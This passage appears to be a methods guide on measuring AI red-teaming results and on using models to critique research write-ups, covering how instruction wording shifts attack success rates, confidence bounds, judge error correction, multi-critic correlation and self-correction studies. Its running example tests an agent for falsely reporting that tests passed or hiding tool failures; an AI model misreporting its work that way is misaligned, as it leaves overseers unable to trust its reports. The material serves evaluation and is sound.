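Automated exercises usually report an attack success rate, the share of tests that produce a failure. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, caution that this rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible. The rate also depends on what the test-writer was told to look for.

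*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some covered any bad behaviour, others specified a single risk, and some included no definition of harmful behaviour.

The researchers then took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to psychological health) at three levels of detail. This gave 45 instruction sets. The same model, with the same settings, wrote 100 tests for each set. The researchers ran every test on five target models, for 22,500 trials, and used the same judge for all of them. The success rates below come from the 20,812 trials with valid results.

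| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |

The most specific instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm but the lowest for the other two kinds of harm. A team choosing between broad and narrow instructions therefore can't rely on the average success rate and should try both.

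The results for length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether the instructions had examples depended entirely on which of the five originals they came from, and those originals differed in many other ways. The order of short and long instructions reversed after a statistical adjustment for such differences. A single model also judged every response. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as the test-writer and then as the target.

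Changing the kind of harm affected success nearly as much as changing the target. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of an exercise largely determines which harms it covers. An exercise can't rule out a kind of harm that its instructions never mentioned, and a low rate for a harm they did mention may reflect the instructions as much as the model. The assumed identity of the tester also affects the results. In *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), success rates ranged from 8% to 28% depending on the method and the imagined tester. Imagined experts usually produced more failures, while imagined ordinary users produced more varied tests.

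If the team asks for "cases where the agent lies about tests passing", the model will write scenarios about test runs and may never write one in which a search returns nothing or a file fails to save. The team should first list the tools and the kinds of failure, then decide how many trials each combination gets. It should publish the instructions with the results so readers can see what the exercise left out.

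### What no failures can show

Suppose the team tests the defeater about long sessions by running 100 trials in which a tool fails hundreds of steps before the agent writes its report. The agent admits the failure every time. If the true rate of false reports is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. This chance equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), so the team has a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the rate.

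If no trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so 1,000 trials give a bound of 0.3%. If some fail, the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives the bound, which is about 7.6% for 3 failures in 100 trials. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a system that uses this method to bound the rate of catastrophic responses within a defined set of conversations.

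A bound of 3% may not be very reassuring, since it allows for up to 300 false reports a month if customers have 10,000 long sessions in that time. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team ran 10 tasks 10 times each and the agent always behaved the same way on the same task, there would be only 10 independent trials, and the bound would be 26%.

The bound applies only to the kind of trial that the team ran. Suppose the 100 trials cover 20 combinations of tool and failure, with 5 trials each. The 3% bound applies to the whole mixture. For any one combination, 5 trials without a failure give a bound of 45%. The team would need 2,000 trials to reach a 3% bound for every combination.

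The calculation also treats trials as random draws, so it doesn't account for an attacker who looks for bad cases rather than coming across them by chance, as a customer would. An agent that fails in one session in 10,000 would probably pass all 100 trials, but it could still fail every time for an attacker who had found the conditions that trigger the failure.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

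Some of the failures a judge reports will be false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of sound responses that the judge does not flag.

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags 0.90p of the trials correctly and 0.05(1 − p) wrongly. Setting the total equal to 0.08 gives:

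0.08 = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

p = 0.03/0.85 ≈ 0.035

The true rate is therefore about 3.5%, less than half the observed rate. In 1,000 trials, the judge would flag about 32 of the 35 real failures and about 48 of the 965 sound responses. Most of its 80 flags would be wrong, even though it judges at least 90% of each group correctly.

The correction is only as accurate as the judge's measured error rates. If the specificity were 97%, the true rate would be 5.7%, and if it were 93%, the true rate would be 1.2%. At 92%, false alarms alone would account for all of the flags. If the team checked the judge on 200 sound responses and measured a specificity of 95%, the margin of error would be about 3 points, which is too wide to rule out any of these values. As with any critic, the team should measure the error rates on responses from the same kind of trial.

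When failures are this rare, it is often better to use the judge only to find candidates and have people check them, as Perez and colleagues recommend for judges that raise many false alarms. Someone on the team can read the 80 flagged trials and discard the 48 false alarms, leaving 32 confirmed failures. They can then read a random 200 of the other 920 trials to look for failures the judge missed. If they find none, the upper bound on the failure rate in the unflagged trials is about 1.5%, or 14 failures. The rate for all 1,000 trials is then probably between 3.2% and 4.6%, and the team does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity to estimate it.

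## Asking a model to find errors in one's own work

Once the team in the invented case has written up its tests, it can ask a model to look for errors before anyone else reads the write-up. The team can send the whole text at once or one passage at a time, with or without the logs and code. It can make an open request or supply a list of checks, and it can use one critic or several.

In 2024, OpenAI trained an early critic, CriticGPT, from a version of GPT-4 to find bugs in code, including bugs people had inserted on purpose. People who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone. In 2026, several researchers tested critics on whole scientific papers by planting errors in them.

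### Errors planted in psychology papers

Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, ranging from wrong statistics to conclusions that went beyond the data. The first set was too easy to separate good critics from bad ones, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A model then compared each system's comments with the list of planted errors.

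| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial service) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended reasoning | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
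| Reviewer3 (commercial service) | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. The best one made about seven comments for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have been about real faults in the original papers and some were probably wrong, but Litvak didn't measure false positives.

Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (publishing a study plan in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system pointed this out. Without these details, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the most favorable one. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the critic has no sentence to question.

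Recall may be lower than 71% for errors that researchers make by accident, since nobody knows how closely Litvak's errors resemble them. GPT-5.4, for instance, was far more reliable at catching the gross flaws that Ho and colleagues inserted than at catching naturally occurring ones.

### An open request or a list of checks

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested how much the wording of the request matters. The researchers planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Some errors misstated a cited paper, some were in the numbers or mathematics, and the rest were general faults, such as an abstract that contradicted the results. The AI critics also reviewed an unaltered copy of each paper so the researchers could count false alarms.

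The researchers tried three prompts. The shortest was a single sentence asking for a referee's report. A 471-word prompt named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples, and a 5,946-word prompt gave detailed instructions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of planted errors that the critic found, and the second is the share of its flags on unaltered papers that were clearly false.

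| Field and critic | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| Astrophysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |
| Machine learning, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% / 5.9% | 65.9% / 10.9% | 72.2% / 11.5% |
| Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | 63.9% / 9.2% | 76.1% / 21.4% | 81.1% / 13.0% |
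| Machine learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% / 3.5% | 48.9% / 21.4% | 51.1% / 22.7% |

Naming the kinds of error to look for gave most of the improvement, but it also produced more false flags. The long instructions reduced these in astrophysics but not consistently in machine learning. A team with limited time can start with a list of about a page and expect to discard more of the flagged errors. A list of checks is different from a request for harsh criticism, which can simply make a critic object more often.

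Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were clearly false, compared with 3% of flags about general faults. Mathematics flags made up half of all false positives. These figures are uncertain because the researchers checked mathematics flags with part of Skepthical, a reviewing system they had built and were also testing. Skepthical combines several models with programs that check calculations and retrieve cited papers. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, with 2.8% of its flags clearly false, and 76.7% in machine learning, with 4.0% clearly false.

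The low rates of false flags look better than they are, partly because the researchers counted only definite objections and left out those that the judges found ambiguous. Three models judged general faults, but they often disagreed (their verdicts correlated at 0.32 to 0.58), and nobody compared their verdicts with a person's. The detection rates are more trustworthy, because a researcher who checked one paper without seeing the models' verdicts agreed with 127 of 132.

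### Single passages, calculations and sources

A model that receives a whole paper in one request may give some parts little attention. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with OpenAIReview, which sends a paper to a model one passage at a time. Each passage comes with its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. The researchers planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, and GPT-5.5 reviewed 24 of them both ways.

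| Kind of planted error | Whole paper at once | One passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Reviewing one passage at a time helped most with errors in the prose. OpenAIReview also gives the model a fixed list of checks for each passage, so splitting the paper may not explain the whole gain. Some of the planted errors that the model still missed may not be real errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous.

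A specialised product can do worse than a plain request. Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the errors in this test. Another program, coarse, found 20.7% with its best model, while a single plain request to the same model found 31.0%. Both programs return only their five to ten highest-ranked comments, which may suit an editor but not someone who wants to find every error.

Calculation tools help if the critic uses them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also tested Claude Code, an agent that could run programs and download papers, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. With the long instructions, it found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. It also found 71% of the mathematical errors, compared with 55% without tools. With the one-sentence request, it wrote no code and found fewer errors than the model alone.

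Skepthical, which automatically retrieves the sources for the statements it checks, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew more of that literature. Claude Code could also have opened the cited papers but never did. A team in a field the models know less well is therefore better off attaching the cited papers than relying on the critic to fetch them.

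The critics in these tests had the papers but not the data and code behind them, and some errors can't be seen in a paper alone. If the invented team's script counted timed-out trials as honest, the write-up would still have "12 of 120", and nothing else in it would contradict that figure. To find the error, a critic would need the script, the logs and an instruction to recount.

### Model and human comments on real papers

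Nguyen and colleagues compared three reviewing systems with the official human reviews of 70 conference papers to see whether the systems raise the points that expert reviewers care about, which tests with planted errors can't show. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both people and models, another 9 only from people, and 15 only from models.

People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty or scope. The models wrote more about specific claims, experiments and formulas. The small overlap suggests that it is worth getting reviews from both a model and a colleague, although it doesn't show whose comments were right.

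User votes on a public version of OpenAIReview provide evidence on whether authors find such comments useful. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample. About 39% of the disliked comments identified a problem that didn't exist, 17% were trivial, and 15% demanded unreasonable detail. Another 22% were correct, but the author had dismissed them.

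The 59% approval rate is weak evidence of precision because 97.5% of the comments received no vote and the voters were anonymous. Most were probably researchers, and those reviewing their own papers would know the subject well but might not welcome criticism. Blind ratings by independent experts would be much better evidence.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When real errors are rare, most of a critic's flags can be wrong, as with the judge that flagged failures in the agent's trials. Suppose 5 in every 100 claims in a team's write-ups are wrong, and a critic flags 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 claims, it flags 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 35 of its 130 flags, or about 27%, are right.

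The flags are still useful. The team would have to check about 700 randomly chosen claims to find 35 errors, but only 130 flagged ones. The unflagged claims are also less likely to be wrong, since 15 of those 870 contain errors, or 1.7%, compared with 5% of all claims.

Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than raising recall. If the critic flagged every wrong claim but still flagged 10% of the sound ones, 34% of its flags would be right. If its recall stayed at 70% but it flagged only 2% of the sound claims, 65% would be right.

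In the audit, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false, but this doesn't measure how often the systems flag sound claims. The audit also counted a flag as correct if it identified any real fault in a paper, however minor. If the team counts only errors that would change its conclusion, far fewer claims are wrong to begin with, and precision falls. If 1 claim in 100 had such an error, only about 7% of the same critic's flags would be correct.

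### Why nine critics can count as two

One way to deal with false flags is to trust only those that several critics raise, but how much this helps depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose n critics each give a verdict on the same claim, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always make the same errors. If the verdicts have a variance of v, their average has a variance of (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent verdicts has a variance of v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of effective votes:

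m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine critics and a correlation of 0.44, m = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or about 2. Adding more critics with the same correlation cannot raise m above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The 0.44 comes from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of the nine-judge result that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. Nine models from seven developers chose the better of two answers for each of 1,000 requests. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single model (95.5%), although a team wouldn't know in advance which model was best.

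In Kohli's main test, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had made errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

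Newer models are more accurate, but their errors can overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a similar task. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

Using models from different companies to produce and check work may not help much. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's own models. Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's models check work produced with another's to make the review more independent, but the gain may have been smaller than they hoped.

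Weaker models made more distinctive errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%). The formula measures how much critics repeat one another, so it can give a high count for a group that is independent but inaccurate.

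### Why pooling still finds more errors

Litvak nevertheless found a large gain when using several systems, from 71 errors to 93. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller gain when pooling six models, from 71.6% to 83.3%. These gains are compatible with Kohli's result because pooling counts an error as found if any critic mentions it, whereas a vote requires most critics to agree.

To see the difference, suppose the 1,000-claim example has two critics, each with 70% recall and a 10% false-flag rate. Their hits have a correlation of 0.44, as do their false alarms.

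| Claims the team checks | Wrong claims flagged (of 50) | Sound claims flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those one critic flags | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Those either critic flags | 41 | 143 | 22% |
| Those both critics flag | 29 | 47 | 38% |

Pooling the critics' findings catches six more errors but adds 48 false alarms. Requiring the critics to agree misses 21 of the 50 errors and raises precision to only 38%. Precision would be 72% if the critics were independent.

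The tasks also differ. Kohli's models had to answer every question, so a misleading question could fool most of them. A critic reading a paper can miss an error because it never examined the sentence containing it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that Skepthical's modules missed citation and numerical errors mainly because they had not selected the statements for checking. Critics that examine different sentences can therefore find errors that the others miss. Running the same model again may not help, since Litvak's repeated runs found no additional errors.

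Pooling creates a lot of work, however. The eleven systems in Litvak's comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before anyone merged the duplicates. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 12 hours per paper. Using two or three different models is more practical. The team should use them to find possible errors, but should not treat their agreement as confirmation.

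### Checking the team's write-up

Before using a critic on the real write-up, the invented team can test it on a copy with ten planted errors. Someone who won't be running the critic should choose them. Five could be changes:

- the number of trials is 210 in one place and 120 elsewhere
- the p-value is 0.003 instead of 0.03
- a cited paper supports the opposite conclusion
- the percentages in a table don't match the counts
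- the conclusion claims that the agent became more honest about everything.

The other five could be deletions. The copy might omit how the team counted timeouts, who graded the answers, how many trials the team excluded, which version of the agent it tested and whether it tried other measures.

Ten errors are too few to measure recall precisely. If the critic finds seven, its true recall could be from about 35% to 93%. But the test can still reveal a serious weakness. If the critic misses all five deletions, it probably finds fewer than half of such omissions. The team can get a better estimate by combining results from several write-ups.

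The team should then delete the altered copy, so that nobody publishes it by mistake, and send the real write-up one section at a time. Each request should start a new conversation, preferably with a model that didn't help write the text, because a model's review of its own work has further problems. The team can attach the logs, the script and the cited papers:

> List every factual claim in this section. For each, quote the sentence and say which log, script or cited paper you checked. Recalculate every number from the logs. State whether the claim is correct, wrong or impossible to check with these files. If you find no errors, say so.

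Omissions need a separate request. The team should write the list of required information itself or take it from a published reporting checklist, because a model's own list may be incomplete. The critic can then look for each item:

> Here is a list of facts a reader needs to judge or repeat this experiment. For each one, quote the passage of the write-up that states it, or write "missing".

This gives the critic something specific to look for when a sentence is missing. Litvak didn't test such a request, so the planted deletions are a useful way to check whether it works.

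Next, the team checks each flag against the evidence, starting with those that could change the conclusion. For example, someone can count the timeouts in the logs to see whether the script miscounts them, or open a cited paper to see whether the write-up misstates it. Asking another model whether a flag sounds right would only add an opinion correlated with the first model's.

Some flags will point to a missing detail rather than an error. Suppose the critic says that the p-value should be 0.047 instead of 0.03, but the two numbers come from different versions of the same test. The version that gives 0.047 includes a continuity correction, which makes it more cautious. Both numbers are correct, but the write-up should say which version the team used.

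The team should record whether each flag was right, wrong or unclear, and how long it took to check. The team can then estimate the critic's precision on the team's own work and decide how many critics it has time to check. Checking can use up much of the time a model saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output.

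A colleague should also read the write-up before seeing what the model flagged. The colleague's review is more likely than the model's to address whether the experiment answers a worthwhile question, and it may reveal an omission that isn't on the team's list.

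## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own output

Instead of using a separate critic, the team in the invented case could ask the model that drafted its write-up to find and fix the draft's faults. The model can repeat the criticism and revision as often as the team likes. This requires very few resources, but a revision can turn a correct statement into a wrong one.

### The loop and the objection to it

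Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trace the cycle of self-criticism and revision to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. Self-Refine (2023) made this a general procedure in which one model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision, with no extra training. Wan, Zhou and colleagues note in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) that Self-Refine improved results by 20% on average across its tasks but only modestly in mathematics.

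The best-known objection came from Huang and colleagues in 2023, who found that the models of the time often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without external feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to guide the revision, but a researcher with an open question doesn't have those answers. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field and found no study in which a prompted model had successfully corrected itself using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

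Both papers are about models that have since been replaced. Separating the benefits of revision from its harms helps show how far the objection still applies.

### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the damage rate *d* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the revision is a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r, so revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r > ad.

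Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then revises them with a repair rate of 30% (the share of wrong answers it corrects) and a damage rate of 10% (the share of right answers it makes wrong). It corrects 6 answers and spoils 8, so accuracy falls to 78%. The repair rate is three times the damage rate, but the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, the repair rate would have to be more than 19 times the damage rate for revision to improve accuracy.

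More rounds of revision don't fix a bad revision procedure. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards r/(r + d) wherever it starts. In the example that level is 75%, so a model that starts at 80% drops to 78% and then 76.8%, while one that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%. The formula closely matched the paper's test results over five rounds of revision, although the strongest model tested was GPT-4 Turbo.

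The table gives rates for newer models, calculated from the shares of changed answers in two studies. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic formulas, in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy every condition, and on hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. Wan and colleagues applied Self-Refine to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

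| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, logic formulas | 60.7% | 58% | 1% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| o3-mini, Game of 24 | 86.7% | 85% | 13% | 86.7% |
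| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% |

The repair rate alone is a poor measure, as the o3-mini row shows. The model fixed 85% of its mistakes, but its overall accuracy did not improve because it changed just as many correct answers to wrong ones.

### How far the objection still holds

Stav and colleagues have the strongest evidence against the objection. Across their five models taken together, revision significantly improved results on every task. It removed about 66% of errors on logic formulas, where a model can check a proposed answer one condition at a time. On the reasoning questions, gains were larger for problem types that two other models had rated easier to verify.

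However, the comparison was with a single first answer, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on one very hard multiple-choice test rose from 13.5% to 20%, even though it changed 63% of its few correct answers to wrong ones. If those questions had five options each, random guessing would also have scored 20%. A fairer test would allow the same number of calls without self-correction, for example by taking the most common of several independent answers. Wan and colleagues cite Huang's finding that this kind of voting can beat self-correction.

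Reasoning models gain less. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Self-Refine lowered average accuracy over five tasks from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains for such models and suggests that they already correct many mistakes before answering. If so, the mistakes that remain are the ones their own checking has missed.

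The Game of 24 results are puzzling because its answers are about as easy to check as those to the logic formulas. Part of the loss may come from the prompts. Another method in the same study, which has the model write and apply a checklist, lowered o3-mini's score on this game from 87% to 0%. The model seems more likely to have misunderstood what answer was required than to have failed at the arithmetic. Wan and colleagues' own method, which has the model restate the problem and its constraints before trying again, raised the two averages to 78% and 72%, so what the model does between attempts seems to make a real difference.

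The objection therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Asking a current model to review its own answer is worth trying when the answer must meet explicit conditions, such as a table whose rows have to add up. It helps much less with judgments, such as whether the evidence supports a conclusion. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and none of the experiments measured repair and damage rates on a research report.

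A very high revision rate is a warning sign. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse than it did with its first clues. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods that revised often were less accurate than those that revised selectively.

A model can also reach a correct final answer without correcting an error in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models, and the models reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in place. A team that publishes a model's derivation needs to check the steps as well as the result.

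### How people and models revise

People do better when they take a second look at an answer. In July 2026, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by Tao, Friedland and colleagues tested people and models on the same three tasks: guessing a film rating from the text of a review, matching an answer to a maths question with the explanation behind it, and answering questions about the order of events. The people and models answered once, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it.

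When people revised their own answers, they improved on all three tasks. Their average error on film ratings fell by 18%, and their accuracy on the maths task rose from 83% to 88%. None of the five main models improved consistently, and all five got worse at film ratings, with errors 5% to 29% larger. In a smaller test on the maths task, accuracy also fell slightly for two newer models, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

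The models' first answers about the order of events were still more accurate, on average, than people's revised ones. The people were paid non-experts who may have hurried the first time and so had more room to improve. The wording of the request also contributed to the models' loss. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues asked the models to change a rating only after finding a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

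Tao and colleagues also had each model answer a second time without seeing its first answer. On the maths and event-order tasks, revision was usually no better than this. They write that it never did significantly better, but in their own results Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% on event order with revision and 53.0% without it (p = 0.002).

They conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information, which is too strong as a general rule. The solution to a logic formula follows from the formula, so a model can improve on its first attempt just by checking further. The rule fits film ratings better, because the text of a review doesn't determine the number its writer chose.

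### Errors that a model treats as its own

A model may be able to correct an error but fail to do so because the error is in its own answer. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then letting the model continue.

Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to correct errors in its own reply that it does correct when they come from the user. To measure it, Tsui places the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message, divides the model's accuracy in the first case by its accuracy in the second, and subtracts the result from 1. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

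Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models, whose training examples contain many corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, many of them simple, so it is not the share of real mistakes that a model would catch if someone else had made them. When models saw their own natural errors presented as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates are a lower bound on what the models could have caught, but they suggest that changing who appears to have written a draft won't fix most of its faults.

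*RiddleBench* (2025) found a similar gap in a reasoning model, QwQ 32B, which correctly judged 44% of another model's flawed solutions but only 17% of its own. But the two sets of puzzles weren't matched. QwQ's own flawed solutions came from puzzles it had failed to solve, so it may have been unable to see the errors in those solutions.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Starting a new session removes the conversation in which the model produced the draft. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 30 samples (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) with five planted errors each. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every sample under four conditions.

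| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, draft and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but its small advantage over a first review in the old session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that one set of results might not be unedited model output.

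The study has one author and tested one model. Reviews from the fresh sessions were also in English and those from the original sessions in Korean, while the scoring program compared both with a Korean list of errors. The evidence for using a fresh session is therefore modest, but opening one takes almost no effort. A team that has already asked for one review in the original session should ask for the next in a fresh one.

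### Resistance to correct feedback

Finding an error may not be enough for a model to correct it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

Detailed feedback improved accuracy a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the correct feedback. On the competition problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25 percentage points short.

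Jiang and colleagues then had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, still got wrong. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. People checked a sample of the classifications and agreed with 96% of them. Neither Claude's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained which problems it kept getting wrong. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

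A test that catches every error and stops the model from changing correct answers doesn't ensure that the model can repair the errors. If the model repaired 30% of the remaining errors in each round, accuracy would rise from 80% to 86%, then to about 90%, and eventually to nearly 100%. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the errors left after that were the ones the model was bad at repairing. A person should probably take over at that point.

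### Three causes and their remedies

A model can leave an error in its draft because it lacks the necessary knowledge, doesn't detect the error, or detects it but can't correct it. Models can detect far more errors than they correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. Tao and colleagues' models changed their wrong answers on the maths task at least three times as often as their right ones, so they could distinguish them to some extent. But even when told that their answer was wrong, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large chose the right one of the three remaining options only 17% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

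| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The error survives in fresh sessions but disappears when the model has the right document | Retrieve the document or attach it |
| Failure to detect | The model fixes the error once someone points to it | A fresh session, another model, or a test that can fail |
| Failure to repair | The model accepts that the passage is wrong but replaces it with another error | Say where and why it is wrong, rule out failed versions, then use another model or a person |

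Repeated self-critique is a particularly poor remedy for missing knowledge. Tayal and colleagues point out that internal feedback can't identify information the model doesn't have. For example, one fresh session found 15 errors in the draft of Song's own paper, but a later review of the reference list found that 7 of its 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. A model can't reliably tell from memory whether a citation is real, so someone has to look it up.

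A second model may notice what the first one missed, but its opinion is not external feedback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that without an independent observation, the second model only draws another inference from much the same material. It may also make the same errors as the first model, as the studies of multiple critics found.

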